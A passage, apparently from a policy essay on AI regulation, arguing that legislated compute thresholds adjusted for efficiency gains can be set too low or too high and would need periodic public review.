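The limits can also do harm if the legislature chooses them badly. If methods improved only 1.6-fold a year and the agency always divided by 3, the threshold would be 6.6 times too low after three years, compared with 4.1 times too high if it had stayed fixed, and the law would burden many companies it was not meant to cover. If the multiplier were really 10, the threshold would be far too high even if the agency divided by 3 every year. The legislature would therefore need to review the limits every few years,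 and companies would lobby over them. But the vote would be public, and because training runs grow several-fold a year, few near-frontier developers could be sure which side of the threshold they would be on when the new limits took effect.
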